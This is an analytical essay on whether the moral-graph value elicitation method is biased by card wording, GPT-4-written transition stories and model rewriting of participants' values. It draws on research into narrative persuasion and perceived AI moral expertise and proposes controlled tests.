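In every row, the shift changes fewer than one vote in ten, but in the last row it turns the likely winner into the likely loser. If support for A were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across 100 comparisons, and the wording changed to A's disadvantage in all of them, about nine majorities would flip, all among the 20 comparisons where support had been between 40% and 60%.

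Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, and this closeness may partly explain why the wording has such a large effect. In the moral graph study, voters rarely disagreed about the direction of an arrow, so many of its arrows may keep their direction despite a shift of this size.

### Two titles for one list

A voter might reject a values card because of something that is only in its title. Klingefjord and colleagues print two criteria from participants who answered the abortion question: whether ChatGPT can help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience, and see her life through the eyes of someone older. Their comparison of ways to state a value gives "Authority" and "Tradition" as the one-word equivalents. A card with these two criteria could be titled "Authority" or "Learning from Elders", but "Authority" suggests obedience, which is not in either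 criterion.

The "Religious Adherence" card could just as well be called "Faithfulness" and keep the same list, which includes feelings of "loyalty and blessing" and the consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs. "Adherence" sounds like compliance with rules, so the blessing may look like a reward for obeying. "Faithfulness" is a word of praise and suggests a relationship. Some readers might think of marriage, and the blessing may look like part of a bond with God.

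A test would randomly assign voters to see the list with one of the two titles or with no title. Everyone would see the same list, competing card and transition story, and neither the summary nor the story could use the words of either title. The group without a title would show whether one title attracts votes or the other repels them. Researchers would need around 510 voters per title to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points between the two titles in a close vote.

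The test would also have to check that the title does not change the content. Separate readers could choose which of several chatbot replies best fits each version, as in the test for added details. If readers of both versions choose the same replies but voters still prefer "Faithfulness", the preference comes from presentation alone. If readers of "Faithfulness" choose replies about trust in God and readers of "Religious Adherence" choose replies about church teaching, the two versions express different values and the comparison is no longer strict.

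Voters may focus less on titles than this suggests. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect which features of a situation people judged morally relevant. Voters make much the same judgment when they read a list of attentional policies, so those who concentrate on the list might be fairly resistant to the title.

Researchers should analyse religious and secular voters separately. The title "Religious Adherence" might gain ten points among believers and lose ten among everyone else, so it would seem to have no effect in an evenly mixed sample. It would still matter in the actual vote, where the software shows people cards close to their own value, so the voters on a religious card may be mostly believers.

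## Stories about someone who changed their values

Voters read a transition story with the two cards. As the designers intend, the story can give voters a reason to think the new value is wiser. It can also lead them to associate the old value with bad feelings and the new one with good feelings. Because the new value comes last, the story can make a mere change look like an improvement.

### How the system writes a story

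A language model first groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For two values from the same group, the system then asks GPT-4 a series of questions and has it turn the answers into a short first-person story. Klingefjord and colleagues print the whole sequence for the move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", in the context "when motivation is an issue".

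| Question to the model | Answer, in short | What is left of it in the story |
|---|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | A sense of achievement and personal growth | Both goals, in the last sentence |
| What became clearer about discipline? | Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than "discipline alone" | The claim, without the word "alone" |
| How did examples of discipline change? | Curious people can be role models too, and often achieve great things | Nothing |
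| How did strategies for discipline change? | It is better to guide people towards their passions | A phrase about sparking curiosity |
| How did the sense of achievement change? | Following one's curiosity can be more fulfilling than forcing oneself to keep to a routine | The contrast between force and interest |

These questions assume that discipline is the wiser value, which is what the vote is meant to decide. The model has to explain what became clearer about discipline and cannot answer that nothing did. If the person had moved from discipline to curiosity instead, the model could presumably have explained just as fluently what became clearer about curiosity.

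The word "alone" also matters. If curiosity is a better motive than discipline alone, a person may still need some discipline, but the narrator of the finished story needs none.

### Exhaustion, astronomy and a realisation

The story has eight sentences and 113 words. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success. They pushed themselves to keep to routines, follow role models and achieve things, but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then they had a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy, which interested them both. The narrator became excited and spent hours learning about the subject. They conclude that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement in a "more enjoyable and sustainable way".

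The narrator remembers only the effort discipline took and how it wore them down, and never mentions anything it helped them finish. The role models and the striving for achievement come from the Discipline card, but the story presents them as causes of fatigue. The eyes that light up are the most vivid item on the Curiosity card, and the story shows this happening. The narrator discovers curiosity by accident, in pleasant company, without anyone persuading them, so a sceptical reader has no advocate to argue with.

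The sentence most likely to sway voters is a short one near the end, "There was no need for discipline or force." It treats discipline and force as nearly the same thing. Voters have to decide whether curiosity makes discipline unnecessary, and the narrator has all but told them that it does.

The narrator also says twice that they "realized" something. People can only realize what is true, so the word implies that the new view is correct. "I came to think" would describe the same change without implying this. The order of events has a similar effect, since people who explain how they changed their minds nearly always believe they now know better.

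If curiosity leads to the same achievements with less strain, as the story claims, that would be a reason to favour it. But the narrator's evidence is a few hours of reading about a hobby they already liked. They don't achieve anything in the story, and one evening's enthusiasm can't show that a way of living is sustainable. The story is also no longer about the parenting question that participants chose, since it has no parent, child or homework in it.

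### Absorbed readers and their objections

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation." Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a state in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of the story. An absorbed reader temporarily loses touch with some of their knowledge of the real world, including facts that contradict the story, and has little wish to stop and object. People who disagree with an open argument tend to think of counterarguments, but stories often imply a view without stating it, and looking for flaws in a story spoils the pleasure of reading it.

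In one experiment, 69 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall, then circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed readers between 10 and 11. Students who enjoyed hard thinking circled about as many as the others. The result fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but noticing false notes could also keep readers from becoming absorbed.

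Another experiment, by Green and Brock, gives better evidence about cause, and its subject is closer to values. Students read a three-page story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on the ice. Each refuses to kill the other for food, and a pilot rescues them. Some students read the story normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a nine- or ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed. The students then rated how far they agreed with statements about loyalty and friendship, such as that people should lay down their lives for their best friend.

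On a seven-point scale, agreement with the story's outlook averaged 4.50 among students who had not read it, 4.65 among those who read it looking for difficult words and 4.86 among ordinary readers. The difference between the two groups of readers remained in one analysis that accounted for how well they had understood the story, but not in another. Ordinary readers still clearly agreed more than students who had not read the story, even though it only shows loyalty turning out well and never argues for it.

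It made no difference whether Green and Brock presented the story of the boy and the dog as fact or fiction, so reminding voters that a language model invented the narrator would probably change little. A more recent review by Green and Appel (2024) still lists reduced resistance to persuasion among the processes that may follow from absorption in a story.

Few people will become absorbed in a 113-word story about discipline. But even slightly weaker resistance to the story could matter, because the system picks stories close to each voter's own value. Some voters will read about a person who gives up the value they have just spent ten minutes describing, and they are the voters most likely to know what is wrong with the story.

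### How much stories persuade, and for how long

Experiments on narrative persuasion mostly concern health or prejudice, and they measure beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. None of the reviews below covers judgments of wisdom. The measured effect of a story depends heavily on what researchers compare the story with.

Stories change attitudes more than no message or a message on an unrelated subject does. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect of 0.28 standard deviations for films, television and radio dramas. An effect of that size would raise a value's share of an evenly split vote from 50% to about 61%, by the calculation used above for print and repetition. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.19 between reading or watching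 a story and holding attitudes that fit it, or roughly 0.39 standard deviations.

Stories have a much smaller advantage over messages that make their case without a story. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies and found that stories changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more, enough to move an evenly split vote to about 57% in favor. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage in their own 14 comparisons, though their estimates were very imprecise.

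Stories are generally no more persuasive than statistics. Xu (2022) pooled 50 studies with 13,113 participants and found practically no difference. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) reported that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives* and found that stories have an advantage overall, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics. For values, it is more useful to compare stories with plain reasons, because there are no statistics on questions such as whether curiosity makes discipline unnecessary.

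Transition stories are written, and the evidence on whether written stories persuade people is mixed. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found that audio and video stories had significant effects but printed ones did not. In Oschatz and Marker's six studies of printed stories, the stories had an advantage of 0.23 over other messages right after reading, but six studies are too few to settle the question.

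Stories can still affect people more than a day later. In Rahmani and colleagues' review, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured more than a day later. These figures come from partly different experiments, and the effect declined in nearly all the studies that followed the same people over time. In Oschatz and Marker's data, stories' advantage over other kinds of message did not shrink, and it was 0.19 for attitudes at follow-ups between one day and six months later. A voter won over by a story may well give the same answer a month later, so asking again then would not reveal whether the story or the value had persuaded them.

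Oschatz and Marker also found that stories had no reliable advantage in changing beliefs, as opposed to attitudes. Thinking that curiosity makes discipline superfluous is a belief, while finding curiosity appealing is an attitude. If the same distinction holds for values, a story should have little advantage over a plain list of reasons with voters who answer the designers' question, and more with voters who simply choose the value they like better.

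### Personal experience in moral disagreements

Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, found that sharing personal experiences, especially of harm, earns more respect from political opponents than presenting facts, because it makes the speaker seem more rational. Many people think that facts will earn them this respect. The researchers conclude that people treat experiences as truer than facts in moral disagreements.

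The narrator of a transition story speaks entirely from experience, including the mild harm of exhaustion. If this makes the narrator seem more rational, Rudnev and colleagues' findings suggest it should also make them seem wiser.

But people can respect someone's reasons for changing without thinking the change was for the better. For example, the participant whose interview produced the "Religious Adherence" card had once thought they were pregnant while at college, and would have had an abortion. They remembered how scared they were and said they had been more concerned about themselves. Later they matured in their faith and stopped being pro-choice. A secular voter who read this might understand the participant much better and still not think they had become wiser.

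In the follow-up survey, 75.2% of participants said they had gained respect for the others, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues cite these figures in support of the stories. Kubin's findings suggest that accounts of personal experience produce respect by themselves, so the figures are weak evidence that voters judged wisdom well.

Real stories like this one could replace the generated ones, as the designers have suggested. They would be better evidence, because somebody lived through the change and can say what came of it. Some would probably also have more emotional pull, because fear of an unwanted pregnancy is a much stronger experience than boredom with routines.

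### What a model puts into a moral story

If a language model writes some kinds of moral story more readily than others, some values will get better stories. *Tales of Morality* (Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues, 2025) compared stories by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4o. People and GPT-4o each wrote about 456 short stories based on the same 59 photographs with moral content. The researchers measured how close each story's vocabulary was to five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

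The human stories were spread fairly evenly over the five themes. GPT-4o's stories concentrated on care, and Rezapour and colleagues conclude that such models neglect purity and loyalty. GPT-4o still emphasized care when the prompt gave it a human writer's moral profile, and even when the prompt described someone who gave full weight to another theme, such as authority, and none to care.

The model's stories were also more cheerful and lacked a clear climax. Two of the examples are about elections. In the human one, a man called Frank hurries to vote for the board of his local lodge and finds only three other ballots, probably from the board members. In GPT-4o's, a whole town gathers with a sense of shared purpose, and a widower votes with his late wife's hopes for unity in mind.

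The study did not ask readers whether the stories changed their minds, so it shows what the model emphasises but not whether that emphasis persuades them. It also covers only one model, which is newer than the one used for the moral graph but much less capable than today's best models. The measure depends on vocabulary, so it could miss a story that shows loyalty without using words associated with it.

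Given those limits, the results suggest that generated stories could favour values concerned with kindness, support and other people's feelings over values concerned with duty, obedience or the sacred. One branch of the moral graph fits this pattern, running from "Religious Adherence", with its feelings of loyalty, to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which is about the user's own relationship with their faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues welcome such moves because they think the winning values are less ideological than the ones participants start with. They may be right, but GPT-4 may also produce warm stories about conscience more readily than about obedience.

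The story about discipline fits less well, since the narrator doesn't care for anyone in it and curiosity comes out ahead because it is more fun. That looks more like the general cheerfulness that Rezapour and colleagues found. The case study's graph is public, so an easy first check would be to count how many of its 100 arrows lead from duty or loyalty towards care, and how many lead the other way.

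### Why the designers want voters to see the change

The designers have a serious argument for using stories. To call a value wiser is to say that someone who adopts it has learned something. In the philosophy they draw on, there is no ultimate rule for ranking two values, so people can only judge whether a particular change from one to the other was an improvement. Two cards side by side show the old and new values but not what the person learned, so on this view voters need a story to judge the change.

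Klingefjord and colleagues also compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which citizens make better-informed judgments because they hear one another's reasons before they vote. A story lets someone who has never tried to live by curiosity hear what it was like for a person who did. The designers report that participants could compare values in the intended sense of "wiser" when they had a story to help them.

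The main weakness in comparing transition stories to deliberation is that a story has one speaker, who has already made up their mind and can't answer questions. In a citizens' assembly, someone who favours discipline could reply that the narrator was tired because they had chosen the wrong goals, or ask what happened once astronomy got hard. Participants also aren't quite learning from each other, because the values come from other participants but GPT-4 supplied the reasons for moving between them.

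The graph contained only one small cycle (a loop such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A), which the designers see as a sign of sound judgment. But if the model tends to propose moves in one general direction, such as from strict values to gentle ones, voters who approved every story would also produce a graph with hardly any cycles.

Klingefjord and colleagues go further and conclude from the experiment that people can assess the quality of a claimed gain in wisdom. To show this, the study would have needed to include some well-written stories in which the claimed gain was false, and to test whether people could tell them from the others.

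### Voting with other materials

Changing what voters read alongside the cards would help to separate the reason from the feelings and from the presumption of progress.

| What voters read | Reasons for the change | Emotional pull | Presumption of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two cards alone | Only what the cards imply | Only from the cards | None |
| The cards and a plain list of reasons | For one value | Little | Little |
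| The cards and the present story | For one value | Towards one value | Towards one value |
| The cards and an equally good story for each value | For both values | Towards both | Towards both |

Voters who see only the cards can't see what anyone learned, so the designers should expect more of them to answer "not sure". That wouldn't count against the stories. It would be more worrying if a clear majority of those who gave a definite answer favoured discipline.

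The study came close to this test in its follow-up survey. It showed participants their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% called their card's position fair. That is some evidence that the verdicts make sense to people when no story is in front of them. But people can accept a ranking as fair even if they wouldn't have reached the same verdict independently, and many participants had probably read stories about these cards.

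The list of reasons would take almost no extra work, because the model already writes one before each story. For curiosity, it would include the shared goal of achievement and the observation that curious people often achieve great things, which the finished story leaves out. Suppose 55% of voters favour curiosity with the cards alone, 75% with the list and 80% with the story. Then the reasons account for most of the gain, and the designers' case looks strong. If only 58% favour curiosity with the list, most of the story's influence comes from something other than its reasons, or from making those reasons easier to grasp. Asking voters a few questions about what they understood could help distinguish between these two explanations.

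The most demanding test requires a good story in favour of discipline. The narrator might follow every new interest, buy a telescope and abandon three projects as soon as the calculations become dull. Then a friend persuades them to record the same star every clear night for a year. By spring they can see in their own figures that its brightness rises and falls, and they realise that discipline has given them what they had hoped to get from curiosity. This story is as easy to write as the original and uses the same devices.

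Researchers could give each story to a separate, randomly chosen group. Suppose 80% of the first group think the first narrator became wiser by moving to curiosity, and 55% of the second think the second narrator became wiser by moving to discipline. Then 20% reject the first story and 45% reject the second, so at most 65% of people would reject at least one story, and at least 35% would approve of both. In general, if shares *a* and *b* approve of the two opposite stories, at least *a* + *b* − 100% of people would approve of both.

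These voters may be judging reasonably. The first narrator is worn out and the second can't finish anything, so each may well have needed the value they adopted. Voters judge whether a person became wiser, and a person can become wiser by correcting their own excess. But an arrow in the moral graph is supposed to hold for everyone in its context, and "when motivation is an issue" covers both narrators. The original story implicitly narrowed that context to people who have had too much discipline, because its narrator is exhausted.

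A fairer pair of stories would start with the same person facing the same problem, preferably the one participants had chosen. Both could be about the parent of the boy who won't do his homework. In one, the parent gives up on timetables, asks the boy what he is building on his computer and uses it to interest him in his maths. In the other, the parent stops waiting for him to become interested and sits down to work beside him at five o'clock every day. Both stories end with finished homework and a happier household, and voters say which parent, if either, became wiser.

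Researchers would still have to check that the two stories are equally well made. They could use Green and Brock's method, asking other readers how absorbed they were and having them circle any passages that seemed false. But if readers circle four passages in one story and ten in the other, the cause may not be the writing. A parent who discovers maths in a computer game may simply be harder to believe than one who sits down at five o'clock. A voter who doubts that the value would work in that household has a good reason to vote against it.

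## Values described by a language model

GPT-4 wrote the transition stories and most of the wording on the cards, so voters in the moral graph trial read almost nothing that a person had written. This could affect their votes, because the model may make a value seem more impressive than the person who holds it would, or may describe a slightly different value.

Researchers have compared moral explanations and advice written by people with those written by models, and measured how an opinion changes when a model rewrites it. But nobody appears to have asked people to rate the wisdom of the same value described once by the person who holds it and once by a model.

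### Students against GPT-4

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short texts explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral violations, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate had written one text in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The researchers did not reveal this at first, and when they asked participants who might have written the texts, only seven suggested a machine.

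For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous, and could state no preference. The selection of texts favoured the students, because trained raters had picked the best answers from 68 students, while the researchers kept GPT-4's first answer to each question. Participants still preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten questions. The table shows how many more times the average participant chose GPT-4 than the student across ten pairs.

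| Question | GPT-4's lead, in pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Agree with more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Participants found neither side reliably more emotional or more biased. GPT-4's lead was larger for moral violations than for breaches of convention.

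Aharoni and colleagues report an overall effect of r = −0.64, with the minus sign indicating a preference for GPT-4. This is large by the usual standards, but it measures how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. On virtue, GPT-4 led by 1.2 pairs, which means participants chose it about 5.6 times out of ten on average and the student 4.4 times, if nobody abstained.

None of the questions was about wisdom, but GPT-4's lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, which are close to the qualities that made people look wise in Rudnev and colleagues' study. GPT-4 had no lead on compassion, which mattered much less in that study. Its prose may therefore help a person who holds a value look wise.

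### An expert as the opponent

Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a model with a stronger competitor than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults in the first of two studies rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o did better than Appiah on almost every measure.

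Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 columns published after the model's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its advice would resemble his style.

In a pilot study, participants chose the more useful of two pieces of advice without knowing the source of either. People recruited online chose GPT-4's advice in 59.6% of cases, business students in 51.3%, and a small panel of academics and clergy in 55.5%. Only the online group's preference was statistically significant. In the main study, a new group recruited online chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time.

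Advice can be useful without being wise, but a question about how to respond to infidelity resembles the parenting and abortion questions in the moral graph trial more than a verdict on armed robbery does. Laypeople judged GPT-4 about as good as an expert on that kind of question. A participant who struggles to put a value into words would therefore probably get a more impressive card from GPT-4 than they could write alone.

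### Better reasons or better prose

GPT-4's lead over the students could come from its reasons or its wording, since the texts differ in both. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber "hurt an innocent man", had bad intentions and took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm". Both condemn the harm and the motive, but GPT-4 also cites a right and a consequence, and its tone is that of a textbook.

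GPT-4's texts were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324. Its first attempts were much longer, so the researchers set a limit of 600 characters. They removed phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets of texts and corrected the grammar, but kept the remaining difference in length because real users would see it too.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the model's apparent moral superiority to its style. Aharoni and colleagues had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to judge what a text means and how good it is.

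The study with Appiah's columns fits the style explanation fairly well. When GPT-4 imitated Appiah's style, the two were nearly level in the main study. But Appiah presumably also gives better reasons than an undergraduate, so GPT-4's lead might have shrunk whatever style it used. Meincke and colleagues also found four dilemmas on which participants who had read the model's advice chose the model less often than others who had not yet seen any advice. On those dilemmas, Appiah had told readers clearly what to do, for example about unattended gear on a beach, while GPT-4 had been more abstract, a difference in substance that polished prose did not make up for.

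In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) report evidence against the simplest version of the style explanation. Thirty people and two early GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, answered 60 questions with a yes or no and a reason. Another 230 participants, in three groups, each read about 45 of these answers, knowing that some came from AI. They guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason.

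Participants were more likely to suspect that a machine had written an answer when it was long or free of typos, but neither length nor typos predicted whether they agreed with it. If superficial polish were enough to persuade people, they should have agreed more often with the longer and cleaner answers.

Participants agreed more with people on questions where nothing moral was at stake, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the models when someone would have to harm another person directly, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but this preference was statistically significant only for text-davinci-003.

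Participants may have agreed with text-davinci-003 simply because its verdicts were against pushing the man. Its verdicts favored such acts less often than people's did, and participants tended to disagree with reasons that mentioned saving lives or preventing deaths.

### Shorter answers with typos

To make the model's writing less polished, Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reasons given by text-davinci-002 in one or two very short sentences of under 120 characters. The instructions asked it to keep the same meaning and ideas but use simple language, make an occasional spelling mistake and imitate the phrasing of three real human answers. The group who read these versions agreed about equally with people and the model on footbridge-type dilemmas.

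Garcia and colleagues think this probably means that linguistic quality affects whether people accept a moral judgment. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that length and typos did not predict agreement. One possible explanation is that the rewriting removed some of the reasoning as well as the polish. A reason that takes several sentences will often lose a step when it is cut to 120 characters, even if the instructions say to keep the meaning.

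The rewriting may also have had little advantage to remove, because the rewritten answers came from text-davinci-002, whose original answers had no statistically significant advantage on these dilemmas. The three groups did differ significantly, but one of them had read answers from text-davinci-003, the model with the clear lead. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that worse prose reduces support for a moral argument.

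The evidence suggests that style contributes to the model's high ratings, but nobody has established how much. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare texts that give the same reasons in different prose.

### Suspecting a machine

People may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with answers they attributed to AI, whether or not they were right about the source. The researchers suggest this is because people favour humans as members of their own group.

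But each participant guessed who wrote an answer and also said whether they agreed with it, so their agreement could have influenced their guess instead of the reverse. Someone who finds a reason repellent may conclude that no human would have given it.

Meincke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by deciding at random which participants learned the source. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of choices when they did not know who had written it and in 46.8% when they did, so the label lowered its share by about seven percentage points. A third group saw only the dilemmas and said they would rather ask an AI such as ChatGPT than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Reading good advice from a model may reduce people's reluctance to consult one, though the third group answered a different question, which could account for some of the gap between them and the participants who knew the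 source.

Voters on a moral graph have just watched a chatbot write their own card, so they can presumably guess that it wrote the others. If they distrust machine writing in general, that should lower their opinion of both cards in a pair equally.

One card may still sound more like a machine than the other. In the experiment by Garcia and colleagues, participants took the words "appropriate", "additionally" and "reason", and a lack of first-person language, as signs of AI. After rewriting removed the more obvious clues, they also relied on words about saving and sacrificing lives, even though the models' answers were no more likely than people's to favor sacrificing one person for the greater good. A card about weighing consequences could therefore seem colder and more mechanical to voters than a card about faith, although GPT-4 wrote both.

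### Grammar corrections that change the argument

A card might also fail to describe the participant's value accurately. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how models edit opinions in 86 student essays for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert commented on their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some instructions asked for a general revision, and others asked only for minimal changes or corrected grammar.

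The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

In one case, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's claim and no longer supports the conclusion. The model also removed "perhaps" and added that the country could one day "truly reap their advantages".

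This example is more convincing than the averages. The researchers measured changes in meaning by converting each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. But new vocabulary can change a text's embedding even if the argument stays the same. The expert's comments also sometimes concerned the content, so a model given those comments and told to correct only the grammar received conflicting instructions.

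Even when told to edit as little as possible, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. Much of what they removed was personal, such as anecdotes and colloquial phrases. This would be a loss for a values card, which is supposed to describe a value that a particular person lives by.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was about 69% higher among participants who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. This comparison is weakened by the fact that participants chose how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

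The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote without help. Since people can be satisfied with text that they don't think sounds like them, the high satisfaction in the moral graph trial can't show how accurately GPT-4 described participants' values.

### More confident, more educated and more alike

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, ran an experiment that is closer to writing a values card. About 1,500 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, much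 as participants in the moral graph trial could ask for changes to their card.

Participants made edits only 23% of the time, and most of these were minor. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, about half of the time because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

Around 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. The model's help made writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100), more optimistic (by 9.6) and slightly more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5). It also made their paragraphs seem clearer (by 9.5) and much more informative (by 23.4). Readers thought the writers who had help were better educated and had higher incomes.

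Models made political opinions look more extreme here but made the essays about money more neutral, perhaps because the tasks differed. The political writers had given the model a position to argue for, while the essay writers could ask it an open question. An interview about values also gives the model a position, so GPT-4 would probably make a participant's value sound firmer rather than more neutral.

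When the model described their values, writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually unconfident gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained only 2.6. Chance explains some of this difference, because anyone with an unusually low score tends to score higher the next time. But the confidence ratings also became less spread out overall, so the writers did come to seem more alike.

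If participants in moral graph elicitation wrote their own cards, the values of articulate people would look better than those of people who find writing hard. A model that brings everyone's prose to a similar standard removes much of that advantage.

However, rewriting a text with a language model can also remove information about the person who wrote it. Nature Asia (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues had models rewrite people's texts. Computer programs that infer personal characteristics from writing were then about six percentage points less accurate. The rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and the writer's concern with loyalty, but the link between religious words and a concern with purity remained. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (2025) similarly found that 12 models changed the moral language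 of texts by amounts that depended on the task and the prompt.

Writers in the political study said they disliked many of these changes, especially seeming more extreme. But warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or prefer their own paragraphs more often. Telling participants to check their cards carefully would probably not be enough to make the cards accurate.

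### A card that covered too many faiths

In the interview behind the "Religious Adherence" card, a participant talked about their own Christian faith, but the card was about following religious beliefs in general. The participant objected that it would endorse other faiths, then accepted it for conversations with fellow Christians.

Someone who cares about being faithful to the Christian God may not see following a different religion as a form of the same value. A chatbot that followed the card might encourage a Muslim user to keep to Islam, which this participant evidently did not want. The card's general wording therefore changed the content of the value, and voters could not tell from the title "Religious Adherence" that the participant accepted the card only for Christians.

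GPT-4's generalising is understandable, because moral graph elicitation is meant to find values that many people can share, and a card about one faith would suit fewer of them. But a broader card could make it easier for the system to merge the values of people who would not recognise each other's faith as wise.

The participant accepted other wording, including the item about feelings of "loyalty and blessing", but we can't tell why from the approval alone. These words may express exactly what the participant meant but could not have put so well. The participant may also have accepted them because they sounded pleasant and the more serious problem had already come up.

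### When the interview changes the value

The conversation may also change what a participant values before the model writes anything down. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) studied how advice from an early version of ChatGPT affected people. According to Aharoni and colleagues, such advice influenced people's moral judgments to a similar degree whether they thought it came from a language model or a human adviser.

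The two 2026 experiments described earlier, on a model's counterarguments and on a chatbot posing as an ethics coach, support the same conclusion. But those models were arguing for a position, openly or secretly. The interviewer in the moral graph trial asked questions and wasn't promoting a verdict, so it should influence people less. Still, its questions push people beyond the rules they start with, and after ten minutes someone may have an answer they had never thought of.

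The designers could reasonably reply that this is the purpose of the interview, because people often hold values they have not put into words. If so, the answer should last, which researchers could test by contacting participants a week later, without the chatbot, and asking what ChatGPT ought to consider in its reply to the same question. Other people would judge whether the new answer matched the card. A comparison group should answer twice without an interview, to allow for ordinary changes of mind.

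### One writer or several

Many of these effects matter less if the same model writes every card. Suppose that a card's appeal to voters has three parts:

- *v*, the appeal of the value itself
- *m*, the boost that any value gets from the model's general style
- *e*, anything the model does unusually well or badly for this particular value

In a vote between cards A and B, what counts is the difference in appeal:

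(*v*<sub>A</sub> + *m* + *e*<sub>A</sub>) − (*v*<sub>B</sub> + *m* + *e*<sub>B</sub>) = (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>) + (*e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>).

GPT-4 may make every value sound more intelligent than its holder would have, but a boost shared by all the values gives none an advantage over another. This is a good reason to have one model write all the cards describing the values, even if its style strongly affects readers.

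The differences in *e* remain. GPT-4 may write better about kindness than about obedience, as the stories that Rezapour and colleagues studied suggest. It may also describe some values less accurately than others, in which case voters judge a different value from the one the participant holds. "Religious Adherence" could be an example, though a single interview can't show that religious values fare worse in general.

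Researchers could test whether the model describes some groups' values less accurately than others'. Before the interview, participants would choose between pairs of chatbot replies to the question they had picked. Strangers would then try to guess those choices, some after reading only the finished card and others after reading only what the participant had typed in the interview. If both groups guessed right 75% of the time for secular participants, but for religious participants the card readers fell to 60% while the interview readers stayed at 75%, that would suggest that the model loses something when it writes religious participants' cards. Without the interview readers for comparison, the lower score might only mean that religious participants' choices are harder to predict.

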